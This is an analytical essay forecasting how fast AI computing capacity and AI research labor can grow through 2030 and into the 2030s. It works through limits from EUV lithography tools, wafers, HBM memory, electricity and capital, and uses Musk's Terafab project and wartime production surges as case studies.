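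Adding the 30 gigawatts in place at the end of 2026 brings the total to 450 gigawatts, or growth of 2.0× a year. This is only slightly above the 1.9× implied by Patel's most optimistic figures for planned supply. It is also hard to imagine American construction reaching ten times its 2025 pace in 2027, so 2.0× is about the highest reasonable estimate.

### What wartime production shows

Denain and Rivière looked for cases where a sudden rise in demand forced manufacturers of complex goods to expand quickly. The table shows how fast annual production grew before and after each shock.

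| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |

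By one estimate, shocks multiplied the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out rubber, where the factor rose much more, and drones, where it rose less. If ASML's growth factor of 1.3× a year were multiplied by the same amount, it would reach 1.8–2.9× a year.

ASML could not expand that fast, mainly because the aircraft and tank programs could draw on existing factories and workers. Car plants already had presses, machine tools and people who knew how to assemble heavy vehicles, but no industry has spare equipment for making EUV mirrors. Drone makers needed even less, since they began in workshops with hardly any special equipment. Wartime production also began from a low level, while ASML and TSMC are already expanding to meet several years of strong demand.

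Synthetic rubber is a closer match for a new fab, because the United States had almost no industry to convert and engineers had to make a chemical process work at scale. Even with enormous government funding, this took four years. The growth factor is high partly because output started so low, which makes it a poor guide to how fast TSMC could expand. Artillery shells are a better guide, because their makers were established companies with working factories. Shell output grew 1.7× a year once governments placed large orders. Shells are far simpler than chips, so 1.7× a year is probably near the most that emergency spending could achieve for wafers.

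Denain and Rivière make a similar distinction in their analysis of robots. They think a demand shock could raise production of precision reducers, the gear units in robot joints, by 10 to 30 times by 2030. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometers and don't need the cleanrooms or nanometer precision that chipmaking requires.

### Musk's million-wafer fab

Elon Musk is testing how far money and urgency can speed up fab construction. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. The plan was to start at 100,000 wafers a month on a 2 nm process and grow to 1 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Electrek estimated that 1 million wafers a month would be about 70% of TSMC's total output across all process nodes.

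*Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) describes the project's two sites: a research fab in Austin, where Tesla broke ground in April, and a much larger factory in Grimes County, Texas. The factory's first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion, and county records outline a possible expansion to $119 billion. Musk wants to build 100 million square feet there, over five times the floor area of the world's largest building (Hong, 2026, *Everything’s bigger in Texas*). SpaceX broke ground at the Grimes County site in early December (Graves, 2026, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*).

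These budgets are far too small for a million wafers a month. If a 2 nm wafer needs the same 20 EUV exposures as a 3 nm wafer, the full factory needs

12 million wafers × 20 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 400 EUV tools,

more than the whole world is likely to have at the end of 2026. At $300–400 million each, they would cost $120–160 billion, which is more than the entire expansion in the county records. Even the first 100,000 wafers a month would need about 40 tools costing $12–16 billion, which would use up most of the $16.8 billion. Musk also wants Terafab to make chips for a terawatt of computing each year. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would take about 4.6 million wafers a month.

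Terafab's discussions with ASML have been more modest, with the team saying it might want up to 100 machines between 2027 and 2030. If all of them were EUV tools making logic chips, they could handle about 250,000 wafers a month, a quarter of Terafab's target. They would also take around a fifth of what ASML would ship in those years at 30% annual growth. ASML has left most of this demand out of its production forecasts because people inside the company consider the plan too ambitious (史 (2026), in *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工*).

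Terafab's schedule has already slipped. ASML was due to deliver an EUV tool to Austin before the end of 2026, but delivery has moved to early 2027 because Terafab's test line isn't ready. *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (Cherney, 2026) reports that Musk hopes for a working test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the third quarter of 2028. Musk called the dates "very aggressive" and said they might not be met. Leading-edge fabs usually take three to five years.

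Patel thinks Musk could build a cleanroom within a year or two but could not quickly develop a manufacturing process. Developing one is hard because small failure rates compound over many steps. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of chips work, compared with 90% if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time. Engineers find faults by running wafers, measuring them and changing the recipe. A wafer takes about three months to finish, so they get only around four full rounds a year. With more money, they could run more wafers in parallel and check partly finished ones, but a full round would still take almost as long.

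Musk is trying to buy this knowledge. Terafab has licensed Intel's newest process, 14A, and its team has grown to almost 300 people, including many hired from TSMC and Intel. The license should save years of basic development. But 史 reports that Intel doesn't expect trial production of 14A until the second half of 2027, with volume production in 2028 if all goes well, so Terafab would be copying a process that nobody had yet run at scale. Terafab also discussed a license with TSMC, but people in those talks thought TSMC would insist on controlling the project.

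*Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker* (Prior, 2026) reports that Tesla has asked Intel about making its chips if Terafab is late. Using Intel's fabs would supply Tesla without adding to the world's capacity. Terafab might produce useful numbers of chips around 2030, but it is unlikely to change the world supply of AI chips much before then. Its orders could also encourage ASML to expand.

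### AI that speeds up its own supply

The case for much faster growth depends on AI doing the work that now requires scarce engineers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and chips. Each loop produces more AI labor, which can speed up the next round.

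They expect AI companies to automate software first and chip production last. If software progress fades, the other loops could still make AI progress accelerate. They think software and chip technology together would more likely than not cause this acceleration, and that all three loops very likely would eventually.

They also estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Better chip technology could raise effective computing power about a millionfold, and more production on Earth could raise it another 100,000-fold. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would multiply it by a further billion. One commenter on the paper pointed out that the production estimate is much firmer than the others, because scientists know how much energy the sun gives off. These estimates don't cover how fast growth would be in its first few years.

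That depends on the delays. If each round takes L years and multiplies output by m, then

growth factor per year = m^(1/L).

If a fab takes three years to build and fill, a round of construction that quadruples chip output gives growth of only 1.6× a year. To keep chip output growing 2.5× a year through new fabs alone, each round would have to multiply output by nearly 16. AI could shorten each round by planning construction, finding faults and training workers, but concrete would still take time to set and wafers would still take time to finish.

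Chip technology has a shorter delay because existing fabs can make better-designed chips. Computation per watt has been improving 1.3× a year. If AI doubled the pace, it would improve 1.3² ≈ 1.7× a year. Nvidia releases a major new generation roughly every two years, so designs that AI improved in 2027 would mostly reach buyers from 2029. Improvement would then average about 1.5× a year from 2026 to 2030. Even that may be too high, since part of the past improvement came from new process nodes, and TSMC needs more than five years to develop one.

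Robots would help even later. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which demand for humanoid robots surges at the end of 2027 because they can do most manual work. They think factories could clearly produce 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5–10 million. At the Abilene site's staffing level, building 100 gigawatts of data centers takes about 400,000 people, so one year of robot production could far exceed that workforce. But most of those robots would arrive too late to raise chip or power supply before 2030, and nobody has yet built robots that can do most manual work.

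Hadshar and colleagues think China and the Gulf states may play a larger part if growth depends on all three loops, because they have strong industry and looser rules. China can build ordinary factories in as little as 6 to 9 months, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. But it still lacks EUV tools. Patel expects it to have working ones by 2030, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production.

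### The highest defensible growth factors

The table gives the fastest yearly growth that seems defensible if money is no obstacle. The rates after 2030 apply to the early 2030s.

| Input | End of 2026 to end of 2030 | After 2030 | What this would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV exposure capacity | 1.4× | 1.5× | ASML's output grows 50% a year from 2029, and tools get faster |
| Leading-edge wafers | 1.4× | 1.5× | TSMC and others have cleanrooms ready for every tool |
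| DRAM, in bits | 1.4× | 1.6× | many new fabs from 2029, then 3D DRAM |
| Power for AI chips | 2.0× | 1.3× | construction at China's 2025 pace, all of it for AI, and then 50% faster each year |
| Computing per watt | 1.5× | 1.7× | AI doubles the pace of improvement in chips from 2029 |

The wafer and DRAM rates cover all customers, so AI's supply can grow faster while governments or high prices divert chips from phones and PCs. The power rate covers AI alone and falls after 2030 because AI companies will have used up the grid's spare capacity and will be expanding from a much larger base. If robots or AI engineers substantially shortened construction times, the rates after 2030 would be too low. EUV tool production would probably be the last to speed up.

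## The growth rate of research labor that each limit implies

Without an emergency program, the supply of AI hardware depends on what chipmakers, utilities and investors already plan. We can compare these plans by working out how fast each would let the world's installed AI capacity grow.

### From wafers, watts and dollars to computing

Most of these inputs also yield more computing per unit each year. The table shows the growth factor of the capacity that companies can add each year, which is the growth in AI's supply of each input multiplied by that gain. The figures use roughly the middle of each range.

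| Limit | Yearly gain per unit | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 1.3× computing per wafer | 2.45× | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| HBM, by bandwidth | 1.4× bandwidth per bit in 2027, then 1.25× | 2.35× | 2.0× | 1.65× |
| HBM, by capacity | none | 1.7× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Electricity | 1.3× computing per watt | 1.95× | 1.95× | 1.7× |
| Capital | 1.4× computing per dollar | 2.1× | 2.0× | 2.0× |

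HBM has two rows because long-running agents may fill the memory with their caches before they use up its bandwidth. The 2028 figures for wafers and HBM assume that AI companies can still take some supply from makers of phones and PCs, but less than in 2027. The electricity row follows the middle estimate of 240 gigawatts at the end of 2030, with 20 gigawatts added in 2026, then 30, 45, 60 and 75 in the next four years. The capital row assumes that spending rises about 50% in 2027 and 45% a year after that.

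### Computing per watt

The gain in computing per watt matters most for electricity, and estimates of it range from about 1.25× to 1.4× a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) has the longest record and found that chips used for AI training had improved 1.28× a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only the leading chips and gives 1.4×. At the low end, AI 2027 projected that the power needed per H100-equivalent would fall from 1,300 watts in 2023 to 550 in 2027, an improvement of 1.24× a year.

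Recent data on the largest data centers support the higher figure. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at a single site has been growing 3.3× a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for electric power doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3× a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that computing per watt grows 1.4× a year. Only a handful of sites set these records, though, so a single company's choice of chip can shift the result.

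OpenAI's data centers suggest that computing power per watt grows about 1.33× a year, since their power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while their computing power roughly quadrupled. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI calculates OpenAI's computing power from its power capacity and the specifications of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, so the ratio mostly reflects Nvidia's product line and isn't independent evidence.

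The evidence fits 1.3× well enough, and 1.4× is quite possible. Energy use per AI task has fallen much faster than either rate implies, and IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calls the improvement unprecedented. But part of that improvement comes from better software, which the efficiency factor already covers.

### Growth of installed capacity

If chip sales grow 2.5× in 2026, the world's stock will rise by 33 million H100-equivalents that year, to about 53 million. The next table adds each limit's yearly capacity to that stock, assuming no chips retire. The ranges in parentheses use the low and high ends of the earlier estimates.

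| Limit | 2027–2028, per year | 2029–2030, per year | End of 2030 relative to end of 2026 | 2030s, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 2.4× (2.2–2.6) | 1.9× (1.7–2.0) | 20× | 1.6× (1.5–1.8) |
| HBM, by bandwidth | 2.3× (2.1–2.5) | 1.8× (1.7–2.0) | 18× | 1.65× (1.5–1.8) |
| HBM, by capacity | 1.9× (1.8–2.0) | 1.5× (1.4–1.6) | 9× | 1.3× (1.25–1.6) |
| Electricity | 2.1× (1.5–2.7) | 1.8× (1.6–1.9) | 15× | 1.5× (1.3–1.7) |
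| Capital | 2.2× (2.0–2.5) | 2.0× (1.7–2.5) | 21× | 1.5× (1.3–1.8) |

By the 2030s the stock and yearly sales grow at about the same rate. The electricity figure for that decade is based on 15% annual growth in the gigawatts added each year. The capital figure is based on 10% growth in spending, because companies would already be spending about $3 trillion a year by 2030. New designs such as 3D DRAM could raise the growth of memory capacity to about 1.6×.

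HBM capacity implies the lowest growth rate in every period. If designers find ways to store long histories in less space, HBM capacity no longer limits growth. Electricity then implies the lowest rate in 2027–2028, and is practically tied for lowest with HBM bandwidth in 2029–2030 and with capital in the 2030s. The differences among the rates for these remaining limits are smaller than their ranges, so their order is little better than a guess.

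Which input limits growth first depends on how much spare capacity each one starts with and how fast each one grows. Memory is the strongest candidate, since it was already nearly sold out in late 2026 and its capacity grows most slowly.

Actual growth will probably be lower than the lowest of the median estimates, since a single limit that turns out tighter than expected is enough to slow growth. If four limits had the same median and were independent, the chance that all four would allow growth at or above that median would be 1 in 16. They aren't fully independent, because a loss of investor confidence would also delay fabs and power plants.

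Growth of 1.6× a year would double capacity every 18 months, compared with every 8 or 9 months now. At 1.3×, doubling would take 32 months. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a similar change for training runs, with their computing power growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Growth in training runs may slow more than growth in research labor, because AI researchers can run in many smaller data centers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that bigger data centers take longer to build, with Meta's Hyperion site needing four to five years.

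### Adding software efficiency

The next table multiplies each rate by the low, middle and high efficiency factors (1.5×, 3× and 9×) to convert capacity into research labor, assuming that the share of computing that runs AI researchers and the tokens per researcher-hour stay constant.

| Limit | 2027–2028 | 2029–2030 | 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 3.6 / 7.2 / 22× | 2.9 / 5.7 / 17× | 2.4 / 4.8 / 14× |
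| HBM, by bandwidth | 3.5 / 6.9 / 21× | 2.7 / 5.4 / 16× | 2.5 / 5.0 / 15× |
| HBM, by capacity | 2.9 / 5.7 / 17× | 2.3 / 4.5 / 14× | 2.0 / 3.9 / 12× |
| Electricity | 3.2 / 6.3 / 19× | 2.7 / 5.4 / 16× | 2.3 / 4.5 / 14× |
| Capital | 3.3 / 6.6 / 20× | 3.0 / 6.0 / 18× | 2.3 / 4.5 / 14× |

Within any period, the choice of limit changes the growth rate of research labor by at most a third, while the choice of efficiency factor changes it sixfold. An error in the efficiency estimate therefore matters much more than an error about which input limits growth.

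Even the high factor looks small compared with some measured price declines. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level, but those declines partly reflect cheaper chips and shrinking profit margins.

Slower hardware growth would probably lower the efficiency factor too. If the middle efficiency factor fell from 3× to 2× in 2029–2030, research labor limited by HBM capacity would grow 3× a year instead of 4.5×. The hardware slowdown would then reduce the growth of research labor more through its effect on software than it does directly.

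### What would change the order

| Change in assumptions | Effect on yearly growth, 2027–2028 and 2029–2030 | Lowest row |
|---|---|---|
| AI capacity reaches only 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030 | Electricity falls to 1.5× and 1.6× | Electricity, then HBM capacity |
| Spending stays flat after 2027 | Capital falls to 2.0× and 1.6× | HBM capacity, with capital next |
| HBM output also grows 1.7× in 2029 | HBM capacity stays at 1.9×, then rises to 1.7× | HBM capacity |
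| Computing per watt and per wafer improves 1.4× a year | Electricity rises to 2.2× and 1.9×, wafers to 2.5× and 2.0× | HBM capacity |

The HBM limit depends heavily on how much memory each agent needs. By the end of 2030, the HBM supply would support 9 times today's capacity, while electricity would support 15 times. If designers reduced the memory each agent occupies by 13% a year, the HBM supply would support as much as electricity by then. Compressed caches have already saved more than that, though longer histories could cancel the saving.

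Faster progress in computing per watt would do little to change whether electricity or wafers limits growth more. Chips that do more computation per watt usually do more per wafer too, so both limits rise together. Replacing old chips wouldn't ease the electricity limit much by 2030 either. If operators swapped all 30 gigawatts of chips in place at the end of 2026 for 2030 models, total computing capacity would rise by only about 11%, because most chips in use by then would already be newer than the ones replaced.

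Flat spending, which analysts currently forecast, would affect the later years more than any other change. Capital would then grow more slowly than wafers, HBM bandwidth or electricity, and some planned fabs and power plants would probably never open.

### Years to ten, a hundred and a thousand times

At a constant growth factor g, multiplying research labor by N takes

years = log N ÷ log g.

| Growth factor per year | Where the rate comes from | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
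|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | HBM capacity in the 2030s, no software gains | 8.8 years | 17.6 years | 26.3 years |
| 1.6× | Logic wafers in the 2030s, no software gains | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 14.7 years |
| 2.5× | Recent growth in chip sales | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 4.6× | Capacity for agent work in the past year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 25× | MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for the AI population | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |

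Epoch AI found 4.6× growth for the past year, which is close to the middle estimate for 2029–2030 if HBM capacity is the limit. But the past year's growth came mostly from hardware, while at least two-thirds of the later growth, measured in doublings, would have to come from software.

The limits tighten over time, so a constant rate is misleading beyond a few years. The dates below start from the end of 2026 and use the changing rates for HBM capacity, the lowest row.

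| Efficiency factor | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2031 | 2040 | 2049 |
| 1.5× | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 3× | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 9× | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

A tenfold increase by 2031 therefore seems likely even if software barely improves, as long as investors keep paying for chips. A thousandfold increase by then requires software to improve 3× every year, even as hardware growth slows. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI power. Labs could reach the tenfold increase sooner by moving more computing to research agents, but they would then run fewer experiments.

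### How earlier joint forecasts have done

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that training runs could keep growing 4× a year through 2030, and that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was likely feasible by then. It found that power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. The supply of both has grown faster than Epoch assumed.

Epoch AI expected the power capacity of US data centers to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 going to other uses and 30 to AI. The United States probably had over 20 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026 and could pass 30 in 2027, three years earlier than forecast. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues.

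The 2024 estimate was low mainly because it capped power supply at what utilities and independent analysts forecast. According to the same study, companies could exceed those forecasts by paying for their own gas plants and fuel. This would add only about 20% to the cost of their hardware and could expand supply considerably within three to five years. AI companies have since begun to do this.

The study did better on chips. It identified packaging and HBM as the constraints at the time, and according to Epoch AI's later count, they still were in 2025. Its median projection for 2030 was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single developer's largest training run. If that developer had a quarter of the world's chips and used 80% of them for that run, the world total would be about 500 million. The limits calculated here imply a total between 470 million and 1.1 billion.

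The study's wafer forecast was its weak point. It projected that leading-edge production would grow 5–20% a year, with about a fifth of the wafers going to AI chips. The study mentioned that Nvidia might outbid Apple for TSMC's best capacity but left this out of its main forecast. By 2026, AI products accounted for more than half of TSMC's 3 nm wafers.

AI 2027's April 2025 compute forecast projected growth of about 2.25× a year, the product of 1.35× from better chips and 1.65× from higher production. Compute has grown faster than that so far.

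| End of year | AI 2027's forecast, H100-equivalents | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 109–134 million, depending on the limit |

The forecast for 2026 was close on power, at 29 gigawatts against an estimated 30, but too low on spending. It put AI data center spending at $600 billion, while the four largest American cloud companies alone plan to spend over $720 billion, although not all of that is for AI.

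AI 2027 also considered wafers very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, because AI used so few of them in 2023. It looked at AI's share of 5 nm and 3 nm production combined, so it missed the shortage that came when nearly every new AI chip moved to 3 nm. But its forecast for the years after 2027 looks sound. It expected wafers to slow production growth to 1.25× a year. Combined with better chips, that gives 1.7× a year, the same as the wafer estimate for 2029–2030.

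A 2026 forecast for a scenario about Europe updates the numbers from AI 2027. In this forecast, annual growth in AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, slows from about 2.2× to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because of the supply of EUV tools, and capacity reaches around 370 gigawatts. With chips improving 1.3× a year, computing power would then grow 1.6× a year, which again matches the wafer estimate. The two aren't independent, however, because both rely on Patel's count of EUV tools. The forecast also puts AI capacity at 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, while the estimates used here reach that level only at the end of the year. Part of the gap may be due to a difference in what the figures include, since Epoch AI's 10 gigawatts for early 2026 left out servers and buildings.

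The record suggests that forecasters underestimate how much companies will spend and build, and that they identify the next bottleneck better than the one after it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put less weight on any single input. It concluded that all the main trends could continue to 2030, and listed investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research as the most credible reasons the pace might change.

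### Ten million researcher-equivalents

The growth rate of research labor is a poor guide to its absolute amount, which depends mostly on how many tokens a day of research takes. At one million output tokens per workday, ten million researcher-equivalents would need about 116 million tokens a second. At thirty million tokens per workday, they would need 3.5 billion a second.

The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the output of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips running Kimi K2.6, and the earlier estimate for a rack with 1,000 long sessions. Each chip draws about 1,700 watts, including its share of the server's power.

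| Input per request | Chips at 1 million tokens | Power | Chips at 30 million tokens | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens, none cached | 66,000 | 0.1 GW | 2 million | 3.3 GW |
| 88,000 tokens, nearly all cached | 180,000 | 0.3 GW | 5.3 million | 9 GW |
| 128,000 tokens, none cached | 790,000 | 1.3 GW | 24 million | 40 GW |

The middle row is the most realistic for research agents. At thirty million tokens, the work in that row takes about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. Building that much new capacity would cost around $450 billion and require 13 or 14 gigawatts of power plants. Without caching, the same work would take more computing power than the world has.

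Published figures for tokens per workday don't all include the same tokens. Meta's employees use about one million output tokens a day. The thirty million comes from *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, which estimates 7–30 million tokens for a day of analyst work with Claude Opus 4.7 and includes every token the model reads. In SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, a typical coding request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. At that ratio, thirty million tokens would include fewer than 100,000 output tokens, so the thirty million figure may represent less output than Meta's one million.

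Token prices give another estimate of the power needed under this broader count. At the post's figure of about $1 per million tokens, thirty million tokens cost $30 per workday. Ten million researcher-equivalents working every day would therefore cost $110 billion a year. If 60% of that pays for running the models, it would rent 5–7 gigawatts of computing capacity at early 2026 prices. If each researcher-equivalent used only one million tokens of all kinds per workday, they would need about 0.2 gigawatts in total.

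The formulas for Kimi K2.6, however, imply that generating 100,000 tokens per workday for each of ten million researchers would take less than 0.1 gigawatts. The price-based estimate is over fifty times higher, presumably because Opus is a larger model, chips often sit idle while agents run code, and providers charge more for cached tokens than those tokens cost to serve. The chip counts in the table are therefore probably too low for a leading model. Artificial Analysis now offers a better measurement by replaying real coding sessions to find how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt.

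Suppose labs gave AI researchers a tenth of the world's computing power at the end of 2026, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. By the table's middle row, that would be enough for 4 million researcher-equivalents if each used 30 million output tokens per workday, or 120 million if each used 1 million. The chips for a very large AI research workforce may therefore already exist, but the models are not yet good enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on Epoch AI's work tasks, in which none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.
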